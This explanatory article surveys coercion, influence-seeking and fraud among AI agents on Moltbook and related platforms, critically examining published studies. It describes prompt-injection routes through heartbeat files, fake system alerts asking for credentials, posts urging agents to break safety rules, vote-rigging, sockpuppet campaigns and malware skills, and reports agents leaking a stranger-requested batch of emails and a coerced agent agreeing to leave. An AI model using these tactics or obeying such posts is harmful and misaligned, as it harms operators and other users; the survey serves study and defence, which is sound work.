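# Coercion, influence-seeking and fraud by autonomous AI agents on shared platforms

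## What are shared agent platforms, and what counts as coercion, influence-seeking and fraud on them?

An autonomous AI agent is a program that runs a large language model in a loop, with tools and a memory, so that it acts without a person approving each step. Its operator is the person or organisation that sets it up, writes its instructions and is responsible for its accounts. Since early 2026, large numbers of agents have interacted on shared platforms. A shared platform is any online place where agents run by different operators read and act on each other's output, such as a forum, code repository or marketplace.

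Most of the field evidence comes from Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum that reserves accounts for AI agents and lets people watch. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a 10a Labs study of 228,684 Moltbook posts, classed about 82% of them as benign. But some accounts order other agents to obey, some seek reach and status, and some promote dubious crypto assets or scams.

### How an agent takes part in a forum

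Many of the agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, open-source software that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. It runs on the operator's own machine and connects a language model to the operator's messaging apps, files and online accounts. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The model reads text called its context and asks to use a tool, for instance to open a file or send data to a website. OpenClaw carries out the request and adds the result to the context, and the model reads it again.

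What makes one OpenClaw agent differ from the next is largely a folder of text files. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, a page of the software's documentation, lists about a dozen files and subfolders, and three of the files matter for conduct on a forum:

- SOUL.md holds the agent's persona, tone and boundaries. The agent loads it at the start of every session.
- HEARTBEAT.md holds a short checklist for the agent's heartbeat, a timer that sets the agent to work at fixed intervals without any message from the operator.
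- MEMORY.md holds the notes that the agent carries over from one session to the next.

By default, OpenClaw runs the heartbeat every 30 minutes, or every hour with some kinds of login. Each time, the model receives a standing prompt to read HEARTBEAT.md and follow it strictly. If nothing needs the operator's attention, the agent replies with a fixed code word, which the software hides from the operator. Zhang and colleagues note that the heartbeat also runs by default in the same session as the operator's own conversation with the agent. Whatever the agent read on a forum during a heartbeat can therefore still be in its context when the operator asks it a question hours later.

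*When Agents Talk* treats all three files as the work of people, and concludes that agents on Moltbook are "closer to directed personas than independent actors". That description fits SOUL.md, but it fits MEMORY.md less well, because the agent can write to that file and may save things there that it picked up from strangers. An agent can also rewrite its HEARTBEAT.md when its operator asks it to. So the text that steers an agent may include passages that its operator has not written or read.

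Joining Moltbook takes five steps, the first three of them once only:

1. The operator sends the agent one line with the address of a skill on Moltbook's website. A skill is an installable instruction file, sometimes with code, that adds an ability to an agent. In this case, as Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, showed, the agent copies a handful of files from the site into its own folder.
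2. The agent registers an account through the site's programming interface and receives an API key, which is its login credential, together with a link for its operator. The operator follows the link to claim the account, confirms an email address and publishes a verification code on X.
3. Following the skill, the agent adds an entry to its own HEARTBEAT.md: if 30 minutes have passed since the last visit, fetch Moltbook's heartbeat file and follow it.
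4. At each heartbeat from then on, the agent downloads that file and works through it. It checks notifications, reads the feed, votes, and perhaps comments or writes a post.
5. To post, it sends a title, a text and the name of a community, which Moltbook calls a submolt. The site may first set a puzzle that a language model solves quickly and a person typing by hand does not.

The interval was originally four hours or more. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) traces this and several later edits to the platform's files, and reports that Moltbook cut the interval to 30 minutes on 5 February. The third step is dangerous because it gives the agent a standing order to obey a document that somebody else can change at any time. Willison pointed out within days of the launch that whoever controls the website, whether its owner or an intruder, can give instructions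 to every agent that follows the routine.

An account's karma is the score it collects from other accounts' votes. Agents can also sort the feed by popularity, and moderators can pin posts to the top of a community. Popularity rankings and pins affect what the next agent reads when its heartbeat fires, which gives agents a reason to manipulate them.

### Moltbook since January 2026

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook in late January 2026. The launch is usually dated to 28 January, though Zerhoudi and colleagues' data begin on the 27th. On 30 January the front page showed 32,912 agents and 3,130 posts. A few days later the site claimed 1.5 million agents, but Nolan (2026), in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, reported that the security firm Wiz had found about 17,000 people behind them. A Wiz researcher said he could register a million agents in minutes.

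Registrations are therefore a poor measure of size. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts over 40 days and found that 120,811 accounts had written them. The number of agents active each day peaked at 33,790 on 11 February and then fell steadily. It is disputed how many of those accounts were agents rather than people or simple scripts.

On 10 March Meta announced that it had agreed to buy the site, as Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026) reported. The price and other terms were not made public. Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr were to join Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI research unit. A Meta spokesperson singled out the founders' idea of an "always-on directory" for connecting agents, in a statement printed in The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*.

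The latest detailed figures are from 1 October 2026, when the Brazilian magazine Exame analysed a sample of 24,538 posts going back to the launch. Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026) gives 2.92 million registered agents, of which 214,000, or 7.3%, had a verified link to a person. Neither number is a count of active users. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia et al., 2026) finds that about 185,000 active agents wrote more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments.

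The forum has also changed. In Exame's sample, ten accounts wrote 52% of the posts from June to September, while the ten busiest accounts in the early weeks wrote 6%. Posts with terms about consciousness and existence fell from 5.4% to 1.1%, while those about agent engineering rose from 15.7% to 27.6% and those about security and permissions doubled to 13.8%. The topic shares are rough because they rest on keywords in titles and opening lines. Exame dates the sharpest change to June, three months after the purchase was announced, and does not attribute it to Meta. The date of the data matters when reading the research, because in February the forum had many accounts, most of them short-lived, and by September its posts came largely from a few programs on a timer.

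### Where else agents meet

A skill registry is a public library from which operators and agents install skills. The main one for OpenClaw is ClawHub, which already held thousands of skills in January. ClawHub is closely tied to the Moltbook forum. Zerhoudi and colleagues extracted 971,325 links from the forum's posts and comments, and 48.4% pointed to ClawHub. A bad skill can do more harm than a bad post because it can run code on the operator's machine, while a post can at worst mislead an agent that reads it.

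Code repositories such as GitHub are also shared platforms when agents write code for them or monitor them. Zhang and colleagues list GitHub issues, the public threads where users report faults, among the sources that agents monitor during heartbeats. By February, agent marketplaces included counterparts of Craigslist and Upwork, sites for launching tokens, and RentAHuman, where agents hire people for jobs in the physical world. Agents may hold and spend money on these sites. The last kind of platform is the message board between agents, which can be as simple as a shared file or channel where agents working on the same job leave each other notes.

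Several of these platforms feature tokens, which are tradable crypto assets that anyone, including an agent, can create in minutes. On Moltbook, tokens most often appear in posts made up of one line of code-like text that names a token and the amount to create. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, such posts accounted for 64.1% of posts in the forum's largest community, or about two in five posts on the whole site.

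### The three behaviours

**Coercion** is pressure by threat or by claimed authority. On a forum it takes the form of an obedience demand, a post that tells other agents to submit, follow or act because of who the author claims to be or what will happen if they refuse. For example, an account that calls itself the sovereign of the forum and announces that every agent must upvote its next post or lose access is using both claimed authority and a threat. *When Agents Talk* classifies such demands as "covert coercion", within a wider class of manipulative posts that also includes love-bombing, fear appeals and anti-human rhetoric, so the total for that class does not show how many obedience demands there were.

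**Influence-seeking** is acting to gain reach, status or control over what other agents or people do. Exame describes an account named vina that averaged 410 posts a day, more than eight times Moltbook's published limit of one post every 30 minutes, or 48 a day. Posting at that rate gains an account reach at the expense of others. The cause could be a plan to dominate the forum, or a badly set timer on an account exempt from the limit. Either would count as influence-seeking, because "seeking" here refers to what the account does, whether or not it has an aim.

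**Fraud** is deception for gain, usually of money, API keys or other assets. Nolan reports that in the first days of Moltbook's fame, the group OpenSourceMalware found 14 fake skills on ClawHub that posed as crypto-trading tools and infected the computers of people who installed them. One reached ClawHub's front page, where it led users to paste in a command that downloaded scripts for stealing data or crypto wallets. Token promotion is harder to classify. Posting about a token, however often, is only spam, but it becomes fraud when the promoter lies about what the token is, who holds it or what buyers will get.

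One campaign can combine coercion, influence-seeking and fraud. An account might build up karma for a month, then use its standing to order other agents to buy a token that its operator plans to dump.

Unlike coercion, persuasion offers readers reasons or information, true or false, and leaves them to act on it. Persuasion can do a lot of damage by itself. Zhang and colleagues built a closed replica of Moltbook and placed false claims in its posts, without instructing or threatening the agents. They then asked the agents questions about software security, finance and academic referencing. The false claims misled the agents in up to 61% of cases, and the appearance that many other accounts agreed had the strongest effect. When the agents routinely saved notes, false claims passed into long-term memory at rates of up to 91%. Both figures come from the worst conditions tested, on a version of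 OpenClaw from January 2026.

Prompt injection differs from both because it needs neither an argument nor a threat. It is text placed where an agent will read it and written so that the agent takes it for an instruction. The operator's orders and a stranger's post reach the model as text in the same stream, and the model can't reliably tell them apart. The injection succeeds when the model treats the text as an order even though its writer had no right to give one. Willison calls the dangerous setup the "lethal trifecta", a term Nolan also takes up: an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send messages out. An OpenClaw agent on Moltbook will often have all three.

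Coercion can be hard to tell from injection. Suppose a post headed "Notice from the Moltbook administrators" orders agents to run a command. If an agent treats the notice as another account's claim to authority and gives way to it, the agent has been coerced. If it processes the notice as though it came from the platform's own heartbeat file, which its operator told it to obey, the post has worked as an injection. Because the wording is the same in both cases, only a record of how the model handled the post could show which occurred.

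### Three possible origins of a bad act

Go back to the self-styled sovereign and its demand for upvotes. There are three ways in which that post could have come about.

The operator may have ordered the post. A person can write the sovereign's persona into the agent's SOUL.md file for the agent to play, or can send the post directly with the agent's API key, without using the model.

A third party may have hijacked the agent, by prompt injection or through a malicious skill. An attacker can also take over the account without touching the agent. In early February, Wiz found that a single key in the website's code gave access to Moltbook's main database, including the credentials of about 1.5 million accounts. Anyone who found the key could have posted as any of those accounts or edited their existing posts.

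Alternatively, the agent may have made the threat without being asked. Moltbook's instruction file encourages agents to take part, with phrases such as "be the friend who shows up", and leaves them to decide what to post. An operator who asked only for participation could find that the model had written a threat.

Mixed cases are common enough to need a rule, and it makes sense to judge each part separately. Suppose an operator tells an agent to become the most-followed account on the forum without saying how, and the agent turns to threats. The operator ordered the influence-seeking, and the agent added the coercion. A slow hijack is harder to classify. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, false claims entered memory during a heartbeat, lost any record of their source, and resurfaced later as the agent's own knowledge. An act based on such a claim would look as if nobody had asked for it,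 even to someone reading the agent's files.

*When Agents Talk* argues that its findings hold whichever of these is true. That is right for the victims, since a stolen API key does them the same harm whether an agent or a person wrote the post. But the post's origin matters for deciding whom to hold responsible, and for any claim about what agents are inclined to do. The evidence of origin (the configuration files, session transcript and memory notes) is normally on the operator's machine, where forum readers can't see it. Pieces of it occasionally leak. Exame found 651 comments that seemed to contain exposed instructions or drafts, some of which began by noting that the user wants a short and genuine comment. Those comments show that a model was working from a prompt, but not who wrote the prompt.

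## How does an agent gain influence on a shared platform?

An account's posts can't influence other agents until those agents read them. On Moltbook, an agent reads what the site returns at its heartbeat. According to Zenity Labs' security report *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, the heartbeat file in February 2026 listed three requests for agents to make: the 15 newest posts from the communities and accounts they follow, the 15 newest posts on the whole site, and the top 10 posts in the "Hot" ranking.

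Getting onto those lists was hard. New accounts started out subscribed to the largest communities, so the two lists of new posts were nearly identical, and crypto spam arrived in the general community every few seconds. Zenity Labs says in one passage that an ordinary post sank out of sight in under a minute, and in another that this took five to ten minutes. The Hot list, by contrast, changed slowly. Some posts had held leading positions for more than 17 days, and a newcomer would have needed about 1,100 upvotes in under a minute to break into the top ten.

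### Writing what agents readily discuss

An agent can gain influence most easily by writing about what other agents already write about. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) grouped 106,136 English-language posts from the forum's first week by the wording of their titles. The largest themes were the consciousness and identity of agents (31%), code infrastructure (22%), and tokens and markets (18%).

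A post's form also affects whether it gets a response. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 16.6% of posts of ten words or fewer drew any comment or upvote, against 84.8% of posts of 500 words or more. Asking a question, at the end or elsewhere, also helped. But the best predictor of a response was the author's existing karma, then its follower count, so an account that already has standing finds it much easier to gain more.

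Researchers at Zenity Labs ran an experiment to see how many agents would follow a link in a stranger's post. The link was harmless, and the page it opened only logged connection details such as the visitor's IP address. The Decoder's *Moltbook, the 'thriving' social network for AI agents* names the researchers as Stav Cohen and Joao Donato.

The researchers began with a handwritten post that resembled a prompt injection. It got five upvotes, several comments and the first visits to the page. When they posted it again, Moltbook suspended the account for duplicate content, and a reworded version drew no votes or comments. Because the live test was so short, luck could explain both results. So they saved a copy of the feed, replaced one post with a draft of their own, and had test agents running on GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus read it. They recorded whether the agents ignored each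 draft, upvoted it, commented or opened the link.

The agents largely ignored simple injections. They skipped or even downvoted posts that looked like spam or pushed hard for engagement, and posts in other languages did worse than posts in English. Stories did well, such as one that began "I audited the Agent Mesh. Here is what I found", and so did open questions and posts about configuration, heartbeats and skills. Zenity Labs suggests that these three terms work because they are already in the agent's context. It gives no success rates for the different posts, so the comparison is rough.

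On the live site, the researchers wrote about an imaginary "agent mesh" that would improve coordination between agents. Automated jobs repeatedly generated a new variant of the text, posted it from one of several accounts and upvoted it from the others. In under a week, more than 1,000 distinct agent endpoints opened the link, in over 1,600 visits from more than 70 countries. The United States had 468 of them, followed by Germany with 72. Other agents also began posting their own versions of the text.

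An endpoint here is an IP address. One agent can appear under several addresses, and several agents can share one. In its conclusion, Zenity Labs refers to "hundreds" of active agents, which is the safer reading. Opening a link is also a small request. The researchers argue that the same method could have delivered harmful instructions. This is plausible because an agent that opens a page then reads it, but they did not test how many agents would have obeyed.

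### Getting votes

The simplest way to get upvotes is to ask for them. An account called SelfOrigin published a post that predicted its own rise to first place in the general community and apologised for tricking agents into upvoting it. In *We sent an undercover agent to lurk on Moltbook*, Spinner and Illingworth recorded 26,729 upvotes and 124 downvotes for the post. *When Agents Talk* reproduces a cruder attempt, headed "URGENT: Execute these 3 upvotes right now", which included a command that would have cast the votes with the reader's API key.

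SelfOrigin's success seems inconsistent with Zenity Labs' finding that agents skip posts that push for engagement. Perhaps the confession made the post interesting. Many of its votes may also have been fake, since votes on Moltbook were easy to fake. An account called CircuitDreamer disclosed a flaw in the site's vote counting (a race condition) in a post titled "The Scoreboard is Fake". *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) points out that the post included working code, which made it both a bug report and an attack tutorial.

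Even honest votes were unreliable. If an agent upvoted the same post again at a later heartbeat, the second vote cancelled the first. Downvotes on posts were also rare, at 0.6% of upvotes in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, so other readers did little to lower an inflated score.

### Running many accounts

An operator can gain influence by running many accounts, which *Hacking Moltbook* by Wiz showed were easy to register in bulk. Moltbook's limit of one post every 30 minutes applies to each account separately, so an operator with 20 mature accounts can post every 90 seconds. The accounts can also vote for one another. On one of Zenity Labs' posts, 14 of the 35 upvotes came from the researchers' own accounts. Finally, the accounts can create an appearance of agreement, which was the strongest influence on agents in the experiments with false claims described earlier.

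None of this takes much labour. Zenity Labs controlled its accounts from a single OpenClaw installation, telling it what each numbered account should post and where. Others relied on posting in volume, as in the Hackerclaw floods of 31 January. Zhang, Mei and colleagues found signs of coordination, such as numbered names or duplicate posts, in 3,734 accounts, or 13.7% of those they studied. One family of names had 141 variants.

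A few accounts can also write a large share of a platform's comments. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) reports that four accounts, EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone, wrote 32.4% of 405,707 comments. Between 97% and 99% of the posts they commented on had fewer than 10 upvotes, compared with about 60% for ordinary commenting. They typically commented within about 12 minutes, while the usual delay was 2.4 hours. The paper treats a 12-second gap in their timing as direct evidence of coordination. The gap is evidence that the accounts shared an operator, though software on similar timers could produce some of the same regularity.

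For a short time, until Moltbook fixed its database leak, an intruder could gain influence more quickly by taking over an account that already had high karma, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More* reported.

### Central positions in the reply network

Li, Ma and colleagues mapped who answers whom. They drew an arrow from each account to every account whose post or comment it had answered, which gave 209,504 arrows among 22,021 accounts. They then measured each account's position in four ways:

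- In-degree is the number of accounts that have answered it.
- Out-degree is the number of accounts it has answered.
- Betweenness is based on how often it lies on the shortest path between two other accounts.
- PageRank, which Google's founders devised for ranking web pages, gives more weight to an answer from an account that is itself prominent.

PageRank works by passing weight along the arrows. Each account divides its own weight equally among the accounts it has answered, so an account that answers everybody gives each of them very little. For an account v in a network of N accounts:

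$$PR(v) = \frac{1-d}{N} + d\sum_{u \to v}\frac{PR(u)}{k_u}$$

The sum runs over every account u that has answered v, and k is the number of accounts that u has answered. The constant d is 0.85, and the first term gives every account a small minimum.

By this measure, eudaemon_0 was the most influential account. It had received replies from 1,244 accounts and had replied to 2,368. MoltReg came second, and Dominus, which writes about trading and coding, came third.

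An account can also become central to the network by replying to many others. The number of accounts an agent had answered (its out-degree) was closely related to its betweenness, which measures how often it lies on the shortest paths between other accounts. The correlation was 0.875, where 1 is a perfect match. FinallyOffline, which presents itself as a cultural publication, had answered 16,766 accounts, or about three quarters of the network, and ranked first for betweenness. Editor-in-Chief, which describes itself as the editorial voice of FinallyOffline, ranked third, so one publication held two of the top three positions. This doesn't show that many agents were listening, because accounts that answered widely were only slightly more likely to draw answers themselves (a correlation of 0.211).

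The account onboardrbot, which offers to help agents launch their own tokens, also became prominent by approaching other agents. It answered 1,555 accounts, which placed it thirteenth for out-degree, and it ranked eighth for betweenness, just above KingMolt. There is little sign that other agents sought it out, since it was not among the top ten by PageRank or the top fifteen by in-degree.

### Supplying tools

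Li, Ma and colleagues argue that influence on Moltbook goes to accounts that provide useful services, whereas human leaders rely more on charm and emotion. The top two accounts in their ranking fit this claim well. MoltReg offers tools for registering agents, posting and searching, and eudaemon_0 promotes ClaudeConnect, a service for connecting agents securely. The rest of the top ten fit it less well. SelfOrigin ranked seventh after answering only two accounts, presumably because of the upvote stunt. Lily, ranked eighth, was a machine-learning student's companion, and m0ther, ranked ninth, played the character of a red fish. The ranking also covers only one week.

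A tool can influence an agent for longer than a post can. A post drops out of view within minutes, but a skill stays in the agent's folder after installation, and its author's instructions can enter the agent's context whenever the agent uses it. A service that handles an agent's traffic has even more influence over it. *When Agents Talk* describes a post that offered all agents free access to Claude Opus 4.5, with settings that would have sent their requests through an outside server, whose operator could have read everything that passed through it. Neither study counts how many agents installed the tools offered, so the size of this influence is unknown.

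### How unequal influence is

Zerhoudi and colleagues measured the concentration of karma with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. The coefficient is the average gap in karma between pairs of accounts, divided by twice the mean karma. It is 0 if every account has the same karma and approaches 1 if a single account has all of it.

The Gini coefficient for karma on Moltbook was 0.935, the value it would have if 6.5% of accounts shared all the karma equally and the rest had none. (Another passage of the study gives 0.966, which would correspond to 3.4%.) The median account had 1 point of karma, while the mean was 29.

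Karma was almost unrelated to how much an account posted and commented, so activity does not explain the gap. The top five accounts had 551,000 karma points between them and averaged ten posts each. The highest-ranked account had 235,000 points and four posts. No post in the dataset had more than 7,858 upvotes, so those four posts can account for at most about 31,000 of its points.

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that such accounts received their karma from outside instead of earning it by taking part. Faked votes would produce a similar pattern if Moltbook later removed them from the posts but not from the karma totals. Either way, high karma on Moltbook is poor evidence that other agents value an account.

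### Do attack posts really score six times as much?

Zhang, Mei and colleagues used pattern matching to flag attack posts, a class that includes prompt injection, social engineering (manipulating the reader instead of exploiting a technical fault) and anti-human rhetoric. Attack posts had a mean score of 309.3, compared with 51.3 for normal posts. The researchers conclude from this that the platform rewards attacks with six times the engagement.

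The mean score of attack posts, 309.3, appears to depend on very few posts. The four highest-scoring posts in the data, all of which the paper labels as social engineering, had 730,718, 730,708, 719,000 and 585,886 points, or 2.77 million together. The detector flagged 15,915 attack instances in posts and comments combined. If all of them were posts, their total score would be 15,915 × 309.3, or 4.92 million, and the four posts would account for 56% of it. If some were comments, the four posts' share would be higher.

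The paper's numbers are inconsistent. Its comparisons of safety-related posts with the rest, and of crypto posts with the rest, both imply about 8.5 million points for the whole forum. Given that total, the means of 309.3 for attack posts and 51.3 for normal posts imply only about 5,600 attack posts, with 1.7 million points among them. The top four posts alone have more points than that, so the calculation must have counted at least two of them as normal posts, whatever their label in the table. If one of the two largest posts is in the attack group, moving it to the normal group would cut the ratio of the means from six to about three.

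It is also unclear who cast the votes, and the count was open to manipulation, so the sixfold figure can't be used to measure what agents like. Three of the four posts came from SlimeZone, EnronEnjoyer and MilkMan, the same accounts that flooded the comments. Zerhoudi and colleagues, whose data cover the same dates, found no post with even 8,000 upvotes. Scores of 700,000 had evidently disappeared before they collected their data, or had never reached it.

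The difference in comments still stands because the voting flaw does not affect it. Attack posts averaged 8.0 comments and normal posts 3.8. A few long threads also account for part of this difference. "The Scoreboard is Fake", which the paper classes as an attack, had 9,941 comments, and without it the average for 5,600 attack posts would be about 6.2, still well above 3.8. But more than half of all comments in the data were exact copies of a template, so a longer thread may mean only that more scripts replied.

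### What influence buys

A place on the Hot list mainly brings a post attention at each agent's next heartbeat. At 48 heartbeats a day, a post that stays on the list for 17 days could reach the same agent up to 816 times, and thousands of agents were active on any one day. Zenity Labs thinks this repetition explains why some posts had more than 100,000 comments. Such exposure is valuable to anyone who wants to put a link or an instruction in front of many agents, even if none of them remembers the author.

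Agents seem to form fewer lasting relationships than people do, judging by reciprocity, the share of connections in which the second account also answers the first. Zerhoudi and colleagues put it at 3.3% and Zhang, Mei and colleagues at 4.1%, while the studies of human platforms that Zerhoudi and colleagues cite report 22% to 60%. Li, Ma and colleagues report 12.9% for the first week. It isn't clear why their figure is so much higher than the other two, but it is still below the human range.

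Conversations barely developed either. In 85.6% of the threads with comments, nobody replied to a comment, and only 0.5% of threads reached a third level. Most authors (91.4%) never commented under their own post. Of the accounts with at least five actions, 92.7% had become inactive before the 40 days of data collection ended.

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found no lasting leaders. Influence passed from one account to another, and agents hardly changed their writing in response to feedback or to the accounts they interacted with. The paper is dated 19 February, three weeks after the launch. The ten accounts that dominated Exame's sample by the summer may be an exception, though the sample does not show whether other agents followed them.

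## How do agents demand compliance from other agents, and how often do they get it?

The most upvoted post of Moltbook's first five days, "A Message from Shellraiser", was a claim to rule the forum. It had 316,857 upvotes, according to *Humans welcome to observe* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 44,411 posts from before 1 February. The paper compares the post to a coronation speech and says it presents membership of the forum as loyalty and submission. A rival called KingMolt responded with "I Am KingMolt – Your Rightful Ruler Has Arrived" and similar posts. Each name soon had a token attached to it.

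### What the demands look like

Shellraiser and KingMolt relied on claims of rank. Neither is known to have had any power over other accounts, so they could do little more than offer membership or threaten exclusion. One account mocked KingMolt for demanding upvotes as "loyalty pledges" and quoted its warning that "ignore = you were never truly an agent". A post for the "Church of MEOWL" made a similar but more extreme threat, promising that "holders shall be spared" when Skynet, the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films, rises.

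Other posts imitate messages from the software that agents run on. Jiang and colleagues reproduce one titled as a system alert, which told agents to confirm their configuration by replying with their stored settings, including login credentials. It threatened to permanently disconnect any agent that took longer than ten minutes. A forum post can't disconnect an agent, but the alert was not obviously absurd, because agents do face real automatic checks, such as the puzzle Moltbook sets before it accepts a post.

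The largest known campaign of this type came from two accounts, Hackerclaw and thehackerman, which were probably run by one operator, according to *When Agents Talk*. On 31 January they published 1,884 posts with the greeting "Hello all! happy to be here", 1,018 of them within one minute. The posts contained fake calls to the site's API and text imitating hidden system tags, both meant to make readers upvote and follow.

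This flood may also have distorted the early counts of manipulation. Jiang and colleagues put 2,977 posts in their manipulative class, and the words most typical of that class include "upvote", "happy" and "this_post_id". If they placed the whole campaign there, one operator wrote 63% of the posts in that class. Nobody has published a separate count of demands for obedience.

Some posts don't disguise their demands. "URGENT: Execute these 3 upvotes right now", the post that included a ready-made voting command, relied on urgency alone.

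In liberation appeals, accounts urge agents to stop obeying people. EnronEnjoyer encouraged agents to question and break their safety guidelines in "Awakening Code: Breaking Free from Human Chains". SlimeZone published "Awakening to Autonomy", and MilkMan published a post whose Chinese title means "path to autonomy". An account named evil called for the "total deletion" of human influence. An agent that took such advice would also become easier for the poster to misuse, so Zhang, Mei and colleagues class these posts as attacks. They found only 646 openly anti-human posts, or 0.47% of the total, compared with 13,644 that were friendly to people.

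### How agents voted on the sovereigns

Judging by votes alone, agents seemed to welcome their would-be rulers. Three KingMolt posts were among the ten most upvoted in Jiang and colleagues' data, with 164,302, 143,079 and 53,267 upvotes. Shellraiser's message had 1,294 downvotes, more than any other post, but that is only 0.4% of its upvotes and normal for a forum where agents rarely downvote. Jiang and colleagues call the leading posts polarising because seven of the ten most upvoted were also among the ten most downvoted. Visibility could explain that overlap just as well, since a post that more agents see gets more votes of both kinds.

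The upvote count is hard to believe. Only 12,684 accounts had published a post or created a community by the end of 31 January, and Shellraiser's message had 25 upvotes for each of those accounts. Some accounts may have voted without ever posting, but votes were also easy to fake at the time.

The downvotes add to the suspicion. "The Coronation of KingMolt" had 164,302 upvotes and at most 44 downvotes, since it isn't among the ten most downvoted posts and the tenth had 44. "I Am KingMolt" had a third as many upvotes but 314 downvotes. It would be odd for real readers to treat two such similar posts so differently, but a script that only upvotes would produce this pattern.

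Agents showed no sign of punishing the post "I Am KingMolt" for demanding loyalty. Its downvotes equaled 0.59% of its upvotes, compared with 0.65% for "The good Samaritan was not popular", which Jiang and colleagues describe as a moral critique.

They also conclude that agents consistently downvote posts asking for unsafe actions. Their example is a post whose author bet that fewer than 10% of agents could run a certain command, which would have made the agent's machine contact an outside address. The post had 100 downvotes, but one post can't establish a consistent pattern, and without the upvote count we can tell little about how agents in general received it. How many agents ran the command is unknown.

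### Why an order can work on a language model

A language model that reads "all agents must upvote this" on a forum can't be sure, as a person could, that the demand came from a stranger, because the post reaches it in the same stream of text as its operator's instructions. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agents of Chaos* that this makes prompt injection a structural feature of such agents rather than a fixable bug. OpenClaw's files name the agent's operator, but the model can't check whether a message comes from that person.

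Agents also comply because developers train models to be helpful, which gives an agent a strong tendency to carry out a clear request it finds in its context. Shapira and colleagues write that agents default to satisfying whoever speaks most urgently, most recently or most coercively. They suspect that training a model to respond to people's distress also makes it easier to exploit through guilt.

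Agents don't obey every demand, because models learn to recognise many attacks and to refuse harmful requests. But they do this by judging what a text asks for and how plausible it seems, so whether they comply depends heavily on the wording.

It is less clear why a threat should work. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), an experiment on models that make audit judgments, uses a distinction from social psychology between normative influence, which works through the wish to be accepted or to avoid a penalty, and informational influence, which works because other people's views are evidence about what is true. The paper argues that a model has nothing to gain or lose, so any influence on it must be informational. If that is right, KingMolt's threat of exclusion would not work as a threat. The fake system alert might still work, because an agent could take it as evidence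 that a real check was under way.

The objection is that models learned from human writing, in which people often give way to threats and reproaches, so a model could do the same without having anything at stake. Shapira and colleagues suggest something similar about guilt and emotional manipulation, and one of their cases, described below, fits this explanation.

### What agents said in reply

Zhang, Mei and colleagues classified 4.9% of the replies to attack posts in their data as compliant and 7.5% as defensive, meaning that the reply warned others or reported the post. Another 17.0% treated the post as a topic for philosophical discussion, and the remaining 70% or so did none of these things.

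The researchers conclude that thoughtfulness is a weakness, because agents trained to discuss ideas treat an attack as an interesting idea. Automated repetition may instead explain at least part of the 17.0%. The most common comment in the dataset, a piece of "contemplation" by an account called botcrong, appeared word for word 10,637 times. If the classification counted those copies as philosophical engagement, a script produced some of the apparent interest.

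The rates also cover attacks other than demands for obedience. Of the attacks the detector flagged, 61.5% were a technical type the researchers call API injection, and 31.9% were social engineering.

The bigger difficulty is that replies are an unreliable measure of compliance. An agent can write "done" without having done anything, or cast the demanded vote without leaving a comment. The 4.9% could therefore overestimate or underestimate obedience. One post in the data came close to a proper test. Its author hid an instruction telling agents to reply with "PINEAPPLE" and their username, so that the reply itself would be the act of obedience. Zhang, Mei and colleagues don't report how many agents did so. *When Agents Talk* likewise measures how much hostile content agents were exposed to, but not whether they acted on it.

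Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, asked how agents respond to instructions in general. They searched 39,026 posts for words that prompt action, such as "run", "use", "must" and "how to", and found at least one in 7,173 posts (18.4%). This shows that agents often give each other advice. The figure doesn't measure risky orders, though it is sometimes read that way, because a recipe would also count.

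Manik and Wang then sorted 5,712 comments by keyword. Most were neutral, hardly any were abusive, and agreement was more common than caution. Comments under posts with action words were more likely to warn against something and slightly less likely to agree. Manik and Wang take this as early evidence that agents correct one another without a moderator.

That is possible, but Manik and Wang's method can't tell a correction from agreement about a danger. Suppose a post says that agents should check their skills for malware, and a commenter answers that unvetted skills are indeed unsafe. The method would count this as an instruction and a rebuke, because the post contains "should" and the comment contains "unsafe". Manik and Wang call the difference significant but report no statistical test. They acknowledge they don't know whether any agent carried out an instruction. The posts they studied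 come from the same public archive that Zhang, Mei and colleagues used, so the two studies are not independent evidence that agents push back.

### Tests that recorded what agents did

Shapira and colleagues set up six OpenClaw agents whose actions they could observe directly. The agents were split between two private Discord chat servers, and each had an email account and a virtual machine on which it could run commands. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn shared one server and ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Doug and Mira shared the other and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks in early 2026, 20 AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that particular failures can happen, so they did not calculate failure rates. They also did not report every unsuccessful attempt to make the agents misbehave.

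Agents often did what a stranger asked without being pressured. Doug and Mira ran commands, listed files and transferred data for a researcher who was not their operator, even when the requests did not serve the operator. They refused mainly when a request looked suspicious, such as a request for their configuration files. A researcher pressured another agent, Ash, by accusing it of a privacy breach and saying that time was running out, and asked for a list of recent emails in a particular format. Ash sent him 124 email records, most of them unrelated to him, and later the full text of nine messages.

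Ash also gave in to guilt. It had published the names of six researchers without their consent, and one of them complained and then rejected every remedy it offered. Ash deleted the names from its memory files, showed him the changes and finally agreed to leave the server. It refused to show him the whole memory file, and it offered to delete that file but later refused. This went on for more than an hour, until Ash's operator told it that the server belonged to it and that it could throw out anyone who wanted it gone. Ash answered, "Understood. I'll stay." Ash gave its operator's word more weight than the researcher's, but it had already agreed to leave before the operator stepped in.

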